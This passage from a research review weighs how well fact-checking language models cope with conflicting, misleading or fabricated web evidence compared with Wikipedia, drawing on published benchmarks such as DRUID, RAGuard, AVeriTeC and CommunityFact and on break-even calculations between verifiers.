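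The averages don't show how erratic some results were. On CounterFact, COIECD lowered one small Qwen model's score by 52 points and raised the largest one's by 19. On NQ, its effect stayed between −5 and +2 points.

### Why the gains shrink

Differences between the default prompts explain part of the pattern. The default prompt for CounterFact contained only the sentence to complete, while those for NQ and DRUID also included instructions and examples. Hagström's team acknowledge that a good prompt might have left the other techniques with little to improve. Some of the 51-point gain therefore comes from the poor prompt that the models started with, and a researcher could inflate gains on natural evidence in the same way by starting from a bad prompt.

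The word "conflicting" also means different things in the CounterFact and DRUID columns. A conflicting CounterFact passage states a false answer, and the model scores a point for repeating it. In DRUID, the team classed a passage as conflicting if its stance did not match the fact-checkers' verdict. That includes all the insufficient passages, which make up 84% of the category. The right response to these is "None", so the DRUID column mostly measures whether a model abstains. A technique that pushes the model to take its answer from the passage can't be expected to help with them, because they contain no answer.

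The gains also vanish on NQ, whose conflicts are of the same type as CounterFact's, so the change of task in DRUID isn't the whole explanation. NQ and DRUID both use longer passages, averaging 1,810 and 700 characters, compared with 46 for CounterFact. When the researchers asked the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B whether each passage was relevant, it accepted only 11% of the conflicting sentences in CounterFact but 76% of the altered passages in NQ. Models often rejected a sentence as irrelevant on the grounds that it was wrong. Similarly, the models tested by Xie's group dismissed swapped names and accepted coherent passages.

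CounterFact therefore ranks models differently from DRUID and NQ. The largest Qwen model without instruction tuning followed 78% of the conflicting CounterFact sentences, and its instruction-tuned version followed 5%. On DRUID, the tuned version scored higher, at 43% against 20%. A rank correlation is 1 if two sets put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Across all 11 models, calculated from the published scores with no technique applied, it is −0.37 between CounterFact and DRUID and −0.06 between CounterFact and NQ. Eleven models are too few to establish a true reversal, but a model's CounterFact score was almost no use for predicting its score on the other sets.

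The gains on CounterFact would be harmful in a verifier that has to meet the truth standard. With its best prompt, GPT-4.1 followed the false sentences 96% of the time instead of 26%, which was the technique's aim, but its accuracy on the same items fell from 73% to 4%.

Like the earlier DRUID experiment, CUB gives models a single passage and includes no reasoning models. Its figures for irrelevant passages in DRUID come from only 17 test cases, so they are too unreliable to be of much use.

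### Misleading threads on Reddit

Neither experiment has much evidence that is both natural and likely to mislead a verifier. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, looked for such evidence on Reddit, where users argue about politics at length. Their dataset, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, almost evenly divided between true and false. They used Google to find Reddit discussions for each claim and collected 16,331 documents in total, averaging 161 words each.

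Some researchers wanted selectively framed evidence and argued that earlier datasets had mostly used fabricated contradictions. They used software to label documents by simulating a fact-checking exam. A language model judged the claims, and each document's label depended on how it affected the model's decision.

| Label | Documents | Share | Claims with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting (helps towards the right verdict) | 2,685 | 16% | 955 |
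| Misleading (leads towards the wrong verdict) | 1,812 | 11% | 788 |
| Irrelevant | 11,834 | 72% | – |

Zeng and colleagues then tested language models with no documents, with documents found by searching the whole collection, and with the documents linked to each claim. Every system did worse with misleading documents than with none. Performance also fell when the systems searched the whole collection, and it fell further with the linked documents.

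The first result is less surprising if documents were labelled "misleading" because they pushed a model to the wrong verdict. The model used to assign the labels is then almost certain to reach wrong verdicts when tested on those documents. For other models the result is a real finding, because it shows that many of the same documents mislead them too. But the test doesn't measure how often they would be misled by documents selected without reference to any model's mistakes.

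Another drawback of labelling documents by their effect on a model is that the labels depend on the model as well as the document. An accurate but badly written discussion could lead a model to the wrong verdict and be labelled misleading, while a false argument for the right verdict could be labelled supporting. Somebody has to read a document, as DRUID's crowd workers did, to know whether it distorts the facts.

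The results for the full collection are more informative about real use, since documents of all three kinds were available. Retrieval might not help there, for at least two reasons, even though supporting documents outnumber misleading ones by about three to two. A supporting document can't raise accuracy if the model would have reached the right verdict anyway, whereas a misleading one can change that verdict to a wrong one. Irrelevant documents may also lower accuracy, as the ten random Wikipedia passages did for ChatGPT in the 2023 experiment.

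Reddit is only one part of the web, and the researchers chose it because its discussions are often controversial. A search that also returned newspapers and government pages would presumably find more good evidence. Still, RAGuard shows that retrieval can do harm even when it returns ordinary arguments between users rather than text fabricated to mislead a verifier. The constructed tests correctly indicated that such harm was possible, but they can't show how large the effect is on the web.

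### How many natural conflicts would a comparison need?

None of these experiments compares natural and constructed conflicts on the same claims, so they don't show whether a well-made constructed conflict would give the same result as a natural one. If it did, researchers could keep using constructed conflicts, which are cheaper and easier to label. But a comparison with too few natural cases could make the two look equivalent when they aren't.

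Suppose a test has 30 natural conflicts and 300 constructed ones, and a verifier handles about half of each correctly. (These numbers are invented.) The standard error of the difference between the two success rates, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is then

$$\sqrt{0.25\left(\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{300}\right)} \approx 0.10$$

A true difference of 10 percentage points would be no larger than this chance variation, so it could easily go unnoticed. Adding constructed cases would barely reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the 30 natural cases.

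Researchers could get a much firmer answer from the 451 claims in DRUID that have evidence on both sides. If they constructed one conflict for each claim, matched to the original conflict in length and stance, the same formula would give a standard error of about 0.03.

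## Whether results from Wikipedia hold for the open web

Without a matched comparison of natural and constructed conflicts, the case against carrying Wikipedia results over to the web is an argument built from separate findings:

- A search of Wikipedia rarely returns false or conflicting evidence.
- A search of the open web often does.
- Verifiers handle such evidence badly.
- Accuracy measured with Wikipedia therefore overstates accuracy on the web.

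Guan and colleagues presented their statements about Wikipedia and the internet as expectations and did not test either one. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the web has no advantages over Wikipedia that could make up for the web's bad pages.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Wikipedia articles sometimes contradict each other. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 short factual statements at random from a copy of the English edition. A language-model agent searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions and flagged 44 of the statements. People confirmed 23 of those, which is 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate may be higher, because the agent could have missed some contradictions.

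Most of these contradictions look like slips. In a larger dataset that the researchers built, 55% of the inconsistencies were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date or a year. One article says that a French nobleman received a duchy in 1515, while a table elsewhere dates the title to 1492, the year he was born.

The contradictions also affect tests of verifiers. In FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, 7.3% of the claims labelled "supported" conflict with something else in Wikipedia, so the right verdict depends on which article the software finds. The rate is 4.0% for AmbigQA, a set of questions labelled as ambiguous or not.

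These figures don't measure how common hoaxes are. The agent would not flag an invented biography of someone whom no other article mentions, because it contradicts nothing. A contradiction somewhere in millions of articles, however, will often be missing from the ten passages a verifier receives. The argument is therefore probably right that conflicting evidence is uncommon in ordinary Wikipedia tests. It is also plausible that fabricated evidence is rare in them, but this study can't confirm that.

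### The source of the 25% figure

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) report that Google results gave conflicting answers to about 25% of 1,510 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They kept up to ten results for each question. One annotator per question read the snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each link, and recorded whether they gave different answers. For 10% of the questions, the snippets gave at least three different answers.

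Different answers don't always contradict each other. The researchers say they deliberately used a looser definition to include text that only seems to answer the question, because it can mislead a model too. For example, when they searched for the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, the results suggested July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. The full pages might have shown that some of those dates referred to something else. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a study of conflicting search results, found that Google's snippets often leave out the context needed to resolve a disagreement. Its counts can't be used to estimate how often search results conflict in general, because its questions came from sources chosen as likely to produce conflicts.

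Semnani's group and Liu's group both used AmbigQA, so their contradiction rates, 4% for Wikipedia and 25% for Google, can be roughly compared. The looser definition and the missing context explain part of the gap. But the Wikipedia figure covers contradictions anywhere in the encyclopedia, while the Google figure covers only the top results. If Semnani's group had checked only the top ten Wikipedia passages, its rate would probably have been lower and the gap wider.

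### Conflict in AVeriTeC

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) reports a much lower figure for the web. Its dataset has 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators broke each claim into questions, answered them from web pages and gave a verdict. They chose "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" for 6.5% of claims overall (6.4% in the training set, 7.6% in the development set and 6.3% in the test set).

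That label describes the verdict after someone has weighed the evidence, so an annotator can still choose "refuted" if nine pages refute a claim and a hoax supports it. The annotators also recorded an average of only 1.07 answers per question, which left little room for disagreement. When two annotators reached different verdicts, new annotators repeated the work, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. This may well have removed some of the most contested claims. However, the label also includes cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but misleads by omitting context, so some of the 6.5% may involve no disagreement between sources.

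The available rates are as follows, including those for two datasets discussed earlier.

| What the researchers counted | Searched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that another passage contradicts | Wikipedia | At least 3.3% |
| AmbigQA answers that another passage contradicts | Wikipedia | 4.0% |
| Supported FEVEROUS claims that another passage contradicts | Wikipedia | 7.3% |
| AVeriTeC claims with the conflict or cherry-picking label | Web | 6.5% |
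| CONFACT claims with a conflict that annotators confirmed | Google | 9.0% |
| AmbigQA questions with different answers in the snippets | Google | 25% |
| DRUID claims with evidence on both sides | Google and Bing | 34% |

The web probably produces more conflicts than Wikipedia, but the size of the difference depends on what counts as a conflict. None of these rates measures fabrication, because pages written in good faith can contradict each other, while copies of the same hoax agree.

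### What natural conflicts cost

Liu and colleagues also measured how well three models answered the questions with and without conflicting snippets. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.1 | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1 | 35.8 | 48.7 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 52.0 | 42.5 | 49.6 |

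The models scored 9 to 17 points lower on questions with conflicts than on those without. Only a quarter of the questions had conflicts, so the overall scores were just 2 to 4 points below the scores on questions without them. Even this smaller gap may overstate the effect of conflicts, because the two groups contain different questions. Conflicts arose for nearly 40% of the questions beginning with "how" but only about 20% of those beginning with "who", and "how" questions may be harder anyway.

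The constructed test predicts a larger loss. In the 2023 experiment, putting a fake sentence beside the gold evidence lowered accuracy by about 46 points for FLAN-T5 and 34 points for ChatGPT, compared with ordinary Wikipedia passages. If a quarter of all claims were affected this way, overall accuracy would fall by about 11 points for FLAN-T5 and 8 for ChatGPT. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but conflicts between ordinary snippets seem to be much less damaging than a sentence written to contradict the evidence directly.

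One of Liu's experiments tested whether a remedy for constructed conflicts works on natural ones. It used a prompt from earlier work that tells the model to find and ignore altered passages. On the questions with natural conflicts, the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 42.5% to 39.1% and Claude's from 35.8% to 31.4%, while Phi-3's rose slightly. Looking for altered passages is of little use when none of the pages has been falsified and some are just out of date or about something else.

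Results on AVeriTeC's conflict label look worse. They are measured by F1, which combines the share of conflicts a system finds with the share of its reported conflicts that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), most models scored below 0.20 on this label, and several never used it. But the same systems also did badly on other rare labels, so part of the problem may be that the label is rare in the training data, rather than that conflicting evidence is especially hard to handle.

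### When would the better verifier change?

Even without knowing the rate of false evidence on the web, it is possible to calculate how high the rate would need to be to change the choice of verifier. With ten Wikipedia passages per claim, FLAN-T5 was right on 93.8% of the FEVER claims and ChatGPT on 92.8%. With only a fake sentence, the figures were 9.4% and 24.0%. If a share $x$ of claims meets only fake evidence and the rest meet passages as good as Wikipedia's, the expected accuracies are

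$$\text{FLAN-T5} = 93.8(1 - x) + 9.4x = 93.8 - 84.4x$$

$$\text{ChatGPT} = 92.8(1 - x) + 24.0x = 92.8 - 68.8x$$

The two models are equally accurate when $15.6x = 1.0$, so $x$ is about 6.4%, and both would then be right 88.4% of the time. Above that rate, ChatGPT is the better choice, although it is worse on Wikipedia.

The same method works for FM2, the harder set, and for claims shown with both a fake sentence and the gold evidence. All figures in the table are percentages.

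| Claims | Evidence for the affected claims | FLAN-T5 | ChatGPT | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Fake sentence alone | 9.4 | 24.0 | 6.4 |
| FEVER | Fake sentence and gold evidence | 48.1 | 58.9 | 8.5 |
| FM2 | Fake sentence alone | 3.4 | 28.2 | 10.5 |
| FM2 | Fake sentence and gold evidence | 29.9 | 43.7 | 17.4 |

On FEVER, using AVeriTeC's 6.5% as the rate of mixed evidence favours FLAN-T5 by a fraction of a point, while using the 25% from Google favours ChatGPT. Neither rate really belongs in the formula, because neither measures how often a fake passage appears beside a good one.

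The calculation also assumes that a real false page is equivalent to one invented sentence, even though the invented sentence may contain artefacts. It assumes that claims with fake evidence are no harder to check than the others, but forgers may well prefer subjects where the truth is difficult to check. Finally, it weights all errors equally, although accepting a false claim can do more harm than rejecting a true one.

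Irrelevant evidence also changes the answer. When the only evidence was ten random passages, FLAN-T5 beat ChatGPT on FEVER by 3.3 points, compared with 1.0 point with ordinary retrieval. If a fifth of all claims had only irrelevant passages as evidence, the break-even share of fake evidence would rise from 6.4% to 9.4%.

Finally, the starting gap of one percentage point on FEVER is only ten claims out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. If FLAN-T5's true lead were 3 points, the break-even share would be 17%, and if it had no lead, ChatGPT would be the better choice as soon as any fake evidence appeared. The calculation still illustrates how a ranking based on Wikipedia can reverse with a fairly modest amount of false evidence.

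### The same claims with different sources

Keeping the verifier and the claims fixed and changing only the evidence source tests the conclusion more directly. Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2021) did this in *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*, using a system trained on FEVER. They tried Wikipedia, Google, scientific abstracts, New York Times articles, and all four together. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on six sets of claims.

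| Claims | Wikipedia | Google | All four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 74 | 72 | 75 |
| Scientific claims | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Climate claims | 43 | 36 | 47 |
| US presidential debates | 1 | 26 | 21 |
| Claims based on search-engine queries | 38 | 61 | 54 |
| FM2 | 24 | 40 | 41 |
| Average | 37 | 47 | 50 |

On average, the system was more accurate with evidence from Google than with evidence from Wikipedia. Its 74% accuracy on FEVER with Wikipedia still overstated its accuracy on the web, since it was right on only 61% of the search-query claims with Google. In this comparison, the drop came from the change in claims rather than the change in evidence source. With Wikipedia as the source, accuracy fell 36 points between FEVER and the search-query claims, and switching to Google recovered 23 of those points.

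The system's mistakes support the same conclusion. Across the four individual sources, it rarely confused "supported" with "refuted", which is the mistake that convincing false evidence should cause. Its most common mistake was answering "not enough information" when the claim could have been settled, because it had not found the right evidence.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to Wikipedia because the researchers used only the introductions of its articles, leaving out any fact that appeared only further down the page. This could explain why Google did better even on FM2, whose claims come from Wikipedia. For FEVER, Google often returned the Wikipedia page that the verifier needed, so the two sources overlapped. The verifier was also a small classifier that predated chatbots, and its tendency to abstain may have protected it from false pages that would mislead a modern model.

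No single source was best for every set. Scientific abstracts gave 60% on the scientific claims, 10 points more than Google, but only 9% on FM2. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, similarly found that PubMed, a database of biomedical research, worked better for specialised health claims and Wikipedia for everyday ones. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a system that merges passages from Wikipedia, PubMed and Google to add evidence that one source may lack. In Stammbach's tests, however, using all four sources lowered accuracy on the search-query claims from 61% to 54%, probably because less useful passages displaced better ones.

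### Large collections cause errors too

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, on 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the model searched the full sources instead of small collections that contained only evidence chosen by annotators. The full sources were a copy of Wikipedia with 5.4 million pages and, for the AVeriTeC claims, 72,768 archived web documents.

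This loss on the two Wikipedia sets can't come from a difference between Wikipedia and the web, because both searches used Wikipedia text. It occurred on the claims labelled "not enough information". For 39 of those 65 claims, the small collection held nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. All of Wikipedia is likely to contain something related, and the model may have treated related passages as proof. Guan's group had removed claims without gold evidence, so their 93.8% and 92.8% don't reflect this kind of error. Accuracy measured that way can overstate how accurate a verifier would be even on Wikipedia.

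The AVeriTeC result is harder to interpret. The small collections contained answers written by annotators, whereas the full collections contained the text of web pages. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cite a page, only 39 had every cited page in their full collection. The model could therefore have lost accuracy even if it was given no false pages.

Some errors had nothing to do with the search. In the small collections, 34 claims that the evidence should have settled ended as "not enough information", although the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 18 of these cases, the model had given a definite verdict, but automatic consistency checks on its reply overturned it. For example, one FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that refutes this and explained the refutation correctly, but wrote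 "supported" as its verdict. The checks detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

On real claims, web evidence can still be much better than none. In results reported by *ClaimCheck*, GPT-4o alone judged 53.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims correctly, which is worse than always answering "refuted" (61.0%). InFact, a system built on GPT-4o that reads stored web pages, reached 72.4%. InFact also breaks the task into several steps, so the evidence may not account for all of the gain. Pavlíček and colleagues cite another experiment in which a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on FEVER claims. Models may have learned many of the facts in FEVER during training, which would leave less for a search to add.

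### The sources that models choose

Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) used more recent claims in *CommunityFact*. They took Community Notes written in 2025 that users of X had rated helpful, and used GPT-5.5 to turn the notes and the posts they were attached to into 15,992 separate claims about politics and finance in five languages. They tested three models with web search on the 3,578 most recent claims and recorded which websites the models cited.

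In the table, F1 is averaged over the true and false claims, with a maximum of 100. The column without search shows each model's better result, with or without reasoning. The overlap measures how closely the websites matched those cited in the helpful notes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | F1 without search | F1 with search | Overlap with the notes | Links per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 54.8 | 75.6 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
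| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.0 | 78.1 | 0.04 | 3.8 |
| Grok-4.3 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 0.62 | 21.9 |

Search raised the scores by 10 to 21 points, and the weakest model with search beat all ten models without it. On these claims, the benefit from useful pages outweighed any harm from false ones. Scores varied widely around the average. GPT-5-nano, for example, scored 84 on Japanese finance and 59 on French finance.

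The overlap figures suggest that models and people use quite different sources. The notes often cited government sites and news organisations, while Gemini's most frequent sources included Google search pages, YouTube and Reddit. But a link to a search page doesn't show what the model read, so Gemini's overlap of 0.04 may partly reflect how it reports its sources. Grok cited about 22 links per claim, against about 1.9 in a typical note, which gave it many more chances to match a link in the note. A model can also reach the right verdict through a different but equally good page. Gemini had the lowest overlap and still scored higher than GPT-5-nano.

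Singh and colleagues then gave the models the links from the notes. Grok's F1 rose by 2.0 points and GPT-5-nano's by 1.5, while Gemini's fell by 0.7, which was not statistically significant. Overlap rose sharply for Grok and GPT-5-nano but not for Gemini. The researchers conclude that the gains came from better-aligned sources, but three models are too few to establish that. The links also came from the notes that had determined the labels, so they pointed the models to the evidence behind the expected answers. Using them was bound to increase the overlap, whether or not the sources were better in general.

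These scores measure agreement with the notes, which are not always right. The researchers' team independently checked a sample and agreed with 90.3% of the labels. The researchers didn't check whether the pages the models cited were accurate, so the overlap doesn't measure how often a model relied on an inaccurate page.

### Published fact-checks

The web also contains published fact-checks, whose verdicts a verifier can copy. Researchers call such fact-checks *leaked evidence*. According to Pavlíček's group, *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) reports leaks for most of the misinformation claims in one dataset of web evidence. In CommunityFact, GPT-5-nano often used factcheckcenter.jp for Japanese politics.

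Removing the original fact-check doesn't solve the problem. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) explains that other organisations may have checked the same claim, and news sites may have repeated the verdict. AVeriTeC's annotators could not use the original fact-check, and their search tool was meant to show only pages older than the claim. Even so, about 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had examined the claim earlier.

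Leaks are also hard to detect automatically. The 2022 study searched for the web addresses of fact-checking sites and for phrases typical of fact-checks, but sometimes flagged the wrong pages. For a claim about infected Cadbury chocolate eggs, it flagged an article about a similar rumour about oranges from Libya. It also flagged opinion pieces that merely complained about "fake news".

Whether a leak is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. A link to a professional fact-check helps someone who wants to know whether an old rumour is true. But a test full of leaks is a poor measure of how a verifier would judge a new rumour, and it can make the web look like a safer source than it is. Leaks count against the original argument because they raise measured accuracy on the web, while conflicts lower it.

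### When only the false page exists

A new rumour presents the opposite problem, because fact-checkers may need several days to publish, and until then a search may return little except the pages that spread the claim. If a verifier repeats a false page from a hoaxer or a state-run site during that time, the cause may be a lack of reliable coverage rather than a preference for bad sources. When there is no reliable page to find, even a verifier that ranked sources perfectly could do no better than answer "not enough evidence".

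Gaps in coverage and poor judgement of sources need different remedies. Better judgement can't fill a gap, although models would do less harm if they were better at abstaining. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare subjects that reliable pages cover well with subjects they don't. Gaps are not the whole explanation, because when a false article was planted in an artificial internet, GPT-5 did far worse even though the true articles were available.

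Coverage gaps also weaken the break-even calculation. ChatGPT's advantage with the fake sentences may come partly from memory, which would not help with a rumour about this morning's news.
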